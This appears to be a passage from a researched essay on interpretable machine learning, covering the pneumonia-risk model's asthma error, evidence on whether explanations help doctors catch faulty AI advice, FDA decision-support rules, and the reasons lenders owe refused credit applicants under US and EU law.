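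The GA2M achieved an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.846 for random forests (which average many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The researchers report that the 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable GA2M did roughly as well. These differences are small, and they give no reason to think a black box was necessary.

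The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one hardly changes the average prediction. But the expert can't get the corrected value from the records. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as harmless, so in the invented example both groups would get about the same predicted risk, although one is much more likely to die at home.

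In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) suggest another remedy, which is to add an input recording whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient and then retrain the model. The retrained model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. Deleting asthma from the inputs is worse, because related inputs such as wheezing could pick up the same pattern and make it harder to notice. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana advises keeping suspicious inputs in the model.

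Like asthma, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it. Patients with no recorded result for one blood test also had a lower risk, perhaps because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

The 1990s team had not noticed the problems with chest pain and lung disease, even though they had models they could read. The rule-learning method in the 1997 study produced 738 candidate rules, and its final sets contained between 90 and 427. A bad rule is easy to miss among hundreds, even if each rule is easy to understand.

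Reading a model also reveals effects in the wrong direction much more reliably than effects of the wrong size. Suppose intensive care had reduced deaths among the asthma patients only to 7%, compared with 6% for the others. The model would then show asthma slightly raising the risk, and a doctor would probably find nothing odd about that. But the predicted risk would still be 13 percentage points too low for an asthma patient whom the hospital sent home.

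### London's reading of the case

London, who wants hospitals to judge medical AI by its tested results, argues that the pneumonia model wasn't biased. It correctly predicted who would die given standard care, which is what its data could be used to predict. A hospital could use it to find patients who do badly despite standard care and might benefit from more. London thinks the case shows why hospitals should use a model only for the decision developers have validated it for.

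Caruana partly agrees. In his 2017 slides, he describes the model as good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care, but says it needs repair before hospitals use it to decide whom to admit. He disagrees about how people discover that a model predicts the wrong quantity, and what they should do next.

London has a strong argument against relying on edits. Every patient's outcome reflects the care that patient received, so correcting the asthma term leaves similar errors in the predictions for other people. He also warns that a readable model can lead people to mistake its associations for causes. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say their curves show correlations, which may change if someone adds or removes an input.

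The project's early papers also support London, because the researchers described the general problem without needing to read a rule. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, pointed out that their data contained only people in hospital. Relying on any model trained on that data therefore meant assuming that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not have a higher one at home. The 1997 study stated much the same assumption and called it necessary for practical reasons.

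But the researchers could not tell from the stated assumption which patients would violate it. The asthma rule revealed one group the model could harm and gave a concrete reason to expect more. An interpretable model therefore seems to have made a real contribution, even if London is right about what was wrong.

### Other ways to find the fault

A clinical trial is the most direct test of a model's intended use. According to the 1997 study, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give the ideal data but would be unethical, because some severely ill people would have to go home. Cooper and colleagues proposed randomising the doctors instead, so that only some received the model's advice.

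Researchers in Canada later ran a similar trial with 1,743 patients at 20 hospitals, which they randomised in groups. Chessman summarises the results in *A critical pathway reduced resource use without compromising safety and effectiveness*. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper describes the trial as a test of giving doctors a model's predictions of deaths. The approach reduced hospital resource use without making patients less safe. The trial shows that researchers can test this kind of advice in practice.

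A trial of that size could still have missed the asthma fault. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each half of the trial has 870 patients, of whom 5% normally die, and that 60 patients in each half have asthma. If doctors using the model follow its advice and send their 60 asthma patients home, and those patients' risk of death rises from 5% to 20%, about nine more people die. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size between two groups with about 43 deaths each. Comparing only the asthma patients would show about 12 deaths against 3, which is much more suspicious, but someone would have to think to compare them. Doctors who knew about asthma might also ignore the advice, which would protect their patients and hide the fault.

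A causal analysis would have revealed the general problem without putting anyone at risk. In such an analysis, the analyst first states the decision, which here is sending a patient home, and then checks what the data show about patients whom doctors sent home. The 14,199 records included no such patients, because everyone in them was in hospital. No statistical method can estimate the risk at home from those records alone. This is a good reason not to use the model for admissions, though it doesn't identify the patients most likely to suffer.

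London argues that if the records had shown what care each patient received, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This would be true only if enough asthma patients went without intensive care, and if they resembled those who received it. If doctors kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, an ordinary ward would look safer for asthma patients than it was.

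The project's other dataset did include people treated at home, but the difficulty remained. In the 2005 study, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) died or became seriously ill. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital. Assuming that these people would have done equally well at home, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the network could reduce admissions from 59% of patients to 43% and save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. If five more of the 132 had become seriously ill at home, the error rate would have doubled to 2.5%. The researchers stated their assumption and called their estimates preliminary.

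### Putting treatment into the prediction

Later researchers have tried to show which treatments a prediction assumes a patient will receive. Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, trained a neural network on intensive care records to predict each patient's risk of death and chance of receiving each of 13 treatments. One group, mostly people recovering from heart surgery, had a low predicted risk of death but a high predicted need for treatment. A doctor who sees both predictions knows that the low risk depends on continued care. The network doesn't estimate what would happen without that care, and the researchers had not yet tested whether doctors find the extra information useful.

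Other methods predict outcomes under a changed policy. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) considers, for example, what would happen if only 10% of people had access to a treatment. It distinguishes such a prediction from an estimate of a treatment's effect, which is the difference between two predictions. The method uses "incremental interventions", which raise or lower each person's odds of receiving a treatment instead of giving everyone the same one. This is often more realistic, but it wouldn't help with the 1980s hospital records, because the odds of home treatment in them are zero and stay zero when multiplied by any number.

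A model of usual care can also serve as a benchmark for a new treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines studies that use a model to predict how patients on a new treatment would have done under the old one, then compare those predictions with the actual outcomes. For example, if a hospital sent 100 asthma patients home and 20 died when the model predicted 5 deaths under usual care, the hospital would have good evidence of harm. This comparison detects harm only after patients have died, and it is fair only if the model predicts well for the kind of patient concerned. The paper also describes many other possible biases.

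*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) makes use of hospitals' updates to their models. After an update, doctors may treat a patient they would have left untreated a month earlier, or the reverse. The study calculates the risk score a patient would have received under earlier versions, and uses earlier patients with similar scores to estimate what would have happened under the other treatment. This method needs no explanation of the model. But it estimates an average effect for everyone with a given score, and the patients with a low score could still include both people with asthma and people in little danger.

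Even a model designed to predict untreated risk is hard to check, because many patients in the test records were treated. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) deals with this by adjusting the records of patients who started taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). It estimates how long each patient would have gone without the predicted illness if they had never taken statins, then tests the model against these adjusted times in the ordinary way. A good score therefore depends on a correct estimate of the statins' effect, whereas the pneumonia models needed no such estimate to predict deaths under usual care.

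Doctors still often use a simple score to decide where to treat pneumonia. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, derived the Pneumonia Severity Index from 14,199 adult inpatients. It sorts patients into five classes of risk. *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that American guidelines recommend this index over other scores, with home treatment for its two lowest classes. According to a 2026 review, *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support*, most major international guidelines recommend that doctors combine a severity score with their own judgement. A doctor who knows a patient has asthma can therefore overrule a low score.

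## Software that advises doctors and whether explanations help them catch errors

A doctor who overrules a pneumonia score because the patient has asthma knows something the score leaves out. It is harder to know when to overrule a program that uses the whole medical record and is usually right. Someone still has to decide whether to follow the program for each patient, and its average accuracy doesn't show which patients it is wrong about.

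Suppose a doctor and a program diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 65 of them, only the program is right about 20, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about 5. The program scores 85 and the doctor 75. A doctor who knows only those scores should always follow the program, and will get 85 right. A doctor who could also tell when the program was wrong would get 95.

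Let h be the share of the program's good advice that the doctor accepts when the doctor's own first answer was wrong, and f the share of its bad advice that the doctor accepts when the first answer was right. The number of correct diagnoses is then

65 + 20h + 10(1 − f)

If an explanation only makes the doctor more willing to accept advice, h and f rise together. The total goes up, because the program is right more often than the doctor when they disagree, but it can't pass 85. To exceed 85, the doctor has to reject more bad advice than good. Explanations are supposed to help doctors do this, but they may instead encourage over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice when one could have known better.

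### Reviewable reasons or a regulator's review

American law treats most software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of it by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To escape regulation as a device, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
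2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or supports such recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

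The eye and breast screening programs analyse images, so they fail the first criterion, and no explanation could exempt them from regulation as devices. If software meets the first three criteria, its developers can either meet the fourth by giving doctors reasons they can review, or accept regulation.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) revises the agency's reading of the criteria. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as keeping many existing policies rather than fundamentally deregulating. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically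 appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating whom the software is for and which inputs it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, on what data and with what results. Each output should present the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. Most of this is evidence about performance rather than the model's inner workings, and the FDA expressly allows for machine learning, so a black box might qualify.

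In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The program meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, so it is a device. It doesn't adequately describe its inputs, disclose whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or identify the variables that most influenced the recommendation. In another pair of examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs is not regulated as a device because it gives the doctor full reports of the studies it relies on and identifies those that best match the patient, while a program that ranks depression treatments without providing this information is a device.

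Developers don't have this choice if the decision is urgent. The FDA considers a doctor responding to a sepsis alarm, for instance, unlikely to have time to review the reasons for it. The agency also says time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions.

The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns the software's intended purpose, not what doctors do with it. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but it doesn't recommend measuring how often doctors catch the software's errors. A developer could therefore avoid the agency's review by supplying reasons that nobody has tested on doctors when the software is wrong.

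It is also unclear how the rule applies to programs that write the reasons for their own advice. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI. It proposed judging risk by how strongly the software directs a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle which of these programs count as devices.

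### An experiment with deliberately biased software

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea behind the fourth criterion, although their software read X-rays and so would not have qualified for the exemption. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short cases, with chest X-rays, about patients who had suddenly become unable to breathe properly, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

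The participants diagnosed two cases without the program and six with its predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the program. One version overestimated the chance of heart failure in patients with obesity. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see only predictions. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, the program scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and the explanation for any score of 50 or more was a heatmap of the X-ray areas that had mattered most.

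Working alone, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The program changed this as follows, in percentage points:

| Program | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from biased advice, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants worse off than with no program.

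University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a version of the software that diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age such as bone density. Its heatmap clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument depends on people recognising a bad reason when they see one, and the trained clinicians here often didn't.

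### Later trials

Newer studies have more mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. This count does not account for the size of each study and groups very different explanations together, but it does not support a general rule that explanations help.

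One of the better results for explanations comes from skin cancer diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% when they saw a program's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The effect was small (0.29 standard deviations) and uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

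Neurosurgeons gained less in an experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes. The 35 surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust, but those ratings do not show whether the heatmaps made the clinicians more accurate.

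Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, often with references. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers to medical questions before and after they saw a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. Physicians who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

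Those averages combine answers that came with a supporting citation and answers that didn't, and physicians responded to the two very differently. With a citation, they accepted good advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but resisted bad advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. In the notation above, h rose from 0.34 to 0.77, and f from 0.08 to 0.65. The gap between them shrank from 26 points to 12, so physicians became much more trusting and less able to tell good advice from bad. In the invented example with 100 patients, the total would still rise from 81 to about 84, one fewer than if the doctor had always followed the program.

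The citations may not have caused all of the change. Three physicians judged which answers had real support, and the supported answers may have differed in other ways, such as how hard the questions were. But overall accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

Doctors with a language model don't always do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own, but again they were not clearly better than the model. The likely reason is that doctors rejected about as much good advice as bad. This gets harder to avoid as programs become more accurate, because they make fewer errors for doctors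 to catch and give more good advice for doctors to reject by mistake.

### Why a bad explanation can persuade

Advice sways doctors even without much justification. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An explanation has to counter this tendency to follow the suggestion, and a plausible one may strengthen it.

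A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, in which case the doctor checks reasons the program never used. Even a faithful and plausible explanation can accompany a wrong conclusion. For example, a heatmap over the lungs looks equally sensible whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The text of a written explanation may also be wrong. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

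*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. A doctor in a hurry may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality and not read it closely. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians followed a program's advice on hospital admission 86% of the time on average, including when it was wrong. More experienced clinicians followed it more often, the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues found, but a sample of ten is too small to be conclusive. The program also seemed to make its mistakes on the hardest cases, where doctors have the most reason to want help but are least able to judge it.

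### Looking for a fault that nobody suspects

Developers have more time than doctors, so explanations might at least help them find a fault before a program reaches a hospital. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately building faults into networks. They trained networks to judge the maturity of bones from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital's tag to every image of a child before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned to use the tag as a shortcut, they put the tag on other images and counted how often the answer changed to "before puberty". They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. They repeated the test with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and with X-rays of knees and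 photographs of dogs.

They then tried saliency maps, concept methods and ranking methods, which are all post-hoc explanations. Concept methods measure how much the output depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as "tag". Ranking methods list the training images that most influenced an output.

When a faulty network was given images of tagged hands, its saliency maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. So a developer who already suspects the tag can get some confirmation. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks that ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the faulty one, so it highlighted the tag slightly more when the tag didn't matter. Concept methods raised fewer false alarms, but they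 only test concepts that somebody has thought to check. No map can highlight the tag in an image that doesn't have one. The methods also struggled to reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model themselves. People who saw a faulty network's predictions with no explanation gave a median score of 4. People who saw any of the explanations gave a median of 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. The median reached 2 only among people who saw explanations from a concept method and had also been told what kind of fault to look for.

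*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the fault is unknown, and gives more reason to hope that some of them can reveal it. Neither paper shows that saliency maps are useless, since researchers used explanations to find that the COVID-19 networks relied on printed text and shoulder positions. But those researchers were looking for shortcuts, and a clean-looking map doesn't show that there are none.

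### The argument against requiring explanations

Some researchers conclude that regulators shouldn't require explanations of decisions about individual patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that post-hoc methods can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but are too unreliable to justify a single decision. A doctor reading a heatmap has to guess what the network found in the highlighted area, and will tend to assume it was whatever the doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead.

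Boris Babic and colleagues made a related argument the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. The second model can match those outputs closely without giving the real reasons for them, so a doctor who reads it gets a false sense of understanding. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective in practice. Grote counts them among the critics who prefer models that are interpretable by design, and notes their view that a fair system for deciding who gets treated first has to use clinically meaningful variables.

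The evidence since 2021 mostly supports both papers. The obvious objection is that a hospital can use validation to decide whether to buy a program, but the doctor still has to decide about each patient. Grote makes this point, arguing that a doctor who doesn't know whether a model's predictors fit medical knowledge can't tell when to override it.

A trial can partly answer that question by testing a rule for when doctors should follow the program, as well as the program itself. If doctors do best by following the program in every case of a certain kind, the hospital can tell them to, and nobody needs a reason for each output. But no trial can cover all the information that a doctor might have and the program might lack. When the doctor has such information, a plain list of the program's inputs is often enough. A doctor who sees that a risk score left out last week's blood test has a good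 reason to depart from the score, even without knowing how the program weighs its inputs. The FDA also asks for this information under its fourth criterion, and it is probably the most useful part of that criterion.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations seem most likely to help when they point the doctor to something outside the program that is quick to check. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline. The doctor doesn't have to trust the software's account of itself, because the page shows enough to tell whether it lists the wrong diagnosis or gets the guideline wrong.

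A simple calculation supports this kind of explanation. Suppose a doctor gets 100 recommendations a day, of which five are wrong, and a careful check would catch four of the five. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking all 100 takes 50 minutes. If each takes ten minutes, the total is almost 17 hours, and the doctor will have to accept most recommendations on trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that the harder an output is to verify, the more people defer to it.

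Some experiments also show explanations working as intended. Two other studies in the review of 13 performance studies found that explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who were given explanations did better overall at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones.

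The language-model citations make checking faster only for a doctor who opens them, and a cited article can support a general statement that is wrong for this patient. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes explanations from methods that push people to consider the evidence for themselves, such as "cognitive forcing". For example, a hospital could make doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the program's. This prevents the program from influencing their first answer, but Everett and colleagues' trial suggests that it doesn't guarantee a better final one.

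### Giving a probability instead

A program can also show doctors when not to follow its advice by reporting how likely it is to be right. These probabilities are calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* treats calibration as the central requirement for safety and recommends that programs pass uncertain cases to an expert.

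Suppose a program is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. It marks 800 of its answers as 95% certain, and 760 of those are right. It marks the other 200 as 70% certain, and 140 of those are right. A doctor who is right 80% of the time in both groups can follow the program for the first 800 patients and rely on their own judgment for the other 200. Together they get 760 + 160 = 920 right, compared with 900 for the program alone and 800 for the doctor alone. The doctor does not need to know why some answers were marked as less certain.

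A hospital can also check this by counting outcomes, whereas checking whether a heatmap is faithful takes a specialist. But the benefit disappears if doctors are also less accurate on the cases that are hard for the program. A doctor who was 65% accurate on those 200 patients would get only 130 right, and would do better to follow the program throughout.

Showing a probability also doesn't protect doctors from a fault that makes a program give high probabilities to wrong diagnoses. Participants in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues saw a score for every diagnosis, and the biased program still misled them. Good calibration on average can hide such a bias. Suppose a program gives 1,000 patients an 80% chance of heart failure and 800 of them have it, so its calibration looks perfect. If 200 of the patients have obesity and only 100 of those have heart failure, the actual rate is 50% for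 them and 87.5% for everyone else. A hospital could find this difference in its own records in an afternoon, but only if someone thought to sort the patients by weight.

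## Credit decisions and the reasons owed to people refused

An applicant can't ignore a lender's refusal the way a doctor can ignore a program's advice, and the accuracy of the lender's model is little comfort. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%, and 30% of the people it refuses would have defaulted. The predictions may be perfectly calibrated and the policy profitable, yet 700 of every 1,000 people refused would have repaid. If the lender refused ten of them only because its files listed somebody else's debts, its accuracy figures would hardly change.

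An applicant who learns they were refused because of a debt can point out that it isn't theirs. Someone whose file is correct may be able to pay off a credit card and apply again, or may discover that the lender relied on something the law forbids. The reason is useful even when the model is reliable. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations so that people could check a system against goals its developers had left out, whereas a refused applicant mainly wants to do something about one decision.

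### What an applicant can do with a reason

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks people's interest in "informed self-advocacy" is important enough to give them a right to explanations from institutions. By this she means, roughly, the ability to represent your interests to the people who make decisions about you and to pursue those interests within their institutions. Banks, employers and courts shape people's lives, and most people can't avoid dealing with them. People need to know how an institution reaches its decisions in order to plan around its rules or object when it breaks them.

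One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled service jobs and did badly on the personality tests that employers used to screen applicants. Behm had bipolar disorder, and reports from earlier jobs indicated that it had not affected his work. To complain that the tests screened out people with his condition, he had to know that employers had rejected him because of the tests.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the ability to contest a decision from justification and recourse, which people often confuse with it. Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model. Experts establish the model's reliability from its overall record, and applicants need only an assurance that competent people have done so. Recourse means advice on how to get a better decision next time, and it assumes that the last decision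 was sound. An applicant who contests a decision assumes it was unsound and wants the lender to reverse it. Huang and Grote therefore define contestability as having information that can serve as a basis for demanding a reversal, and this evidence must be strong enough to trigger a review.

They then ask whether counterfactual explanations provide that information. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example, "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Lenders can produce one by repeatedly running the model on altered applications, without understanding how the model works.

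But many such statements are true at once. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. Suppose she earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 of it towards debts, a ratio of 30%, but the bank has recorded $2,500, or 50%. If the bank tells her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough, she will spot the mistake immediately. If it tells her that she needed $20,000 more in savings, that may be equally true, but she will start saving instead of questioning the bank's records. A bank that doesn't want to reopen its decisions can choose which statement to send, a practice known as explanation hacking.

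A simpler remedy for wrong data is to show applicants the bank's record and ask whether it is correct. Huang and Grote recommend this over any counterfactual. Colorado has adopted something similar in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a federal court order restricts its enforcement for now. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, people will be able to see and correct the personal data behind an adverse decision, and to ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable.

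But seeing the record isn't always enough to challenge a decision. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) mentions Glenn Rodríguez, a New York State prisoner who was refused parole in 2016 after a secret scoring program rated him as high-risk. Rodríguez had found a wrong answer in his assessment, but he could not show that it mattered because the company that made the program would not disclose how much the answer counted. Running the program again with the corrected answer would have shown in seconds whether the error changed his score.

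Discrimination is harder to expose this way. A woman who isn't white might get the same decision if the model treated her as a man or as white, but a different one if it treated her as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing the combinations. American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate on nine grounds, which can be combined in 2⁹ − 1 = 511 ways. Even testing every combination can miss discrimination. If race isn't among the model's inputs, changing it can't change the output, but the model may still be using postcodes that closely track race.

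Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit is necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. The proposal would help someone like Rodríguez, who already suspected a particular error, more than someone with no suspicion. Huang and Grote leave open how much the service should cost and who should pay for it.

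### The American rule

The United States has required lenders to give reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low.

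The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender must list it. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

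It also allows the lender to give a reason as brief as "length of residence", without describing how or why that factor counted against the applicant. That is enough to prompt someone to check whether the lender has the right address history. But an applicant whose file is correct doesn't learn how much longer to stay at the same address, or whether staying would make any difference.

In June 2022, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. According to the circular, Congress and the courts intended the requirement to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants learn how to improve their credit or correct a mistake. An endnote warned that post-hoc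 explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

The circular is no longer in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on using the sample forms for refusal letters. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the agency withdrew 67 documents at once because its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance, and that it did not dispute their content. The circular had given a clear warning to lenders whose models can't be explained, but it was an interpretation of the Act and Regulation B. Its withdrawal did not change the requirement in either to give specific reasons, which still applies to those lenders.

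Banks' own advisers still treat the requirement as strict. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) considers a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. It advises that "insufficient income" would be an inaccurate reason, since the income was sufficient, and that the letter should refer instead to whether the income would continue.

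The reason given for a refusal is now less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination. In April 2026 the CFPB removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that fell more heavily on a protected group. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that the rule still forbids using a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. An applicant whose letter cites "length of residence" would now have to show that the lender chose the factor for that purpose, and the letter will not include the lender's purpose.

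The new version took effect on 21 July 2026, and at least two lawsuits challenge it. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms filed one in May, and the parties will submit arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

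### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

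The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. As with Aisha's mortgage, the difficulty is that the company could still choose which differences to mention.

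Dun & Bradstreet had objected that the details were a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right in advance. This arrangement seems sensible because an authority can check whether an explanation is faithful without publishing the model, though the applicant may have to trust the authority's judgment.

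Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds another right. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR's rules on decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 clearly covers final decisions that a loan officer makes using a system's score.

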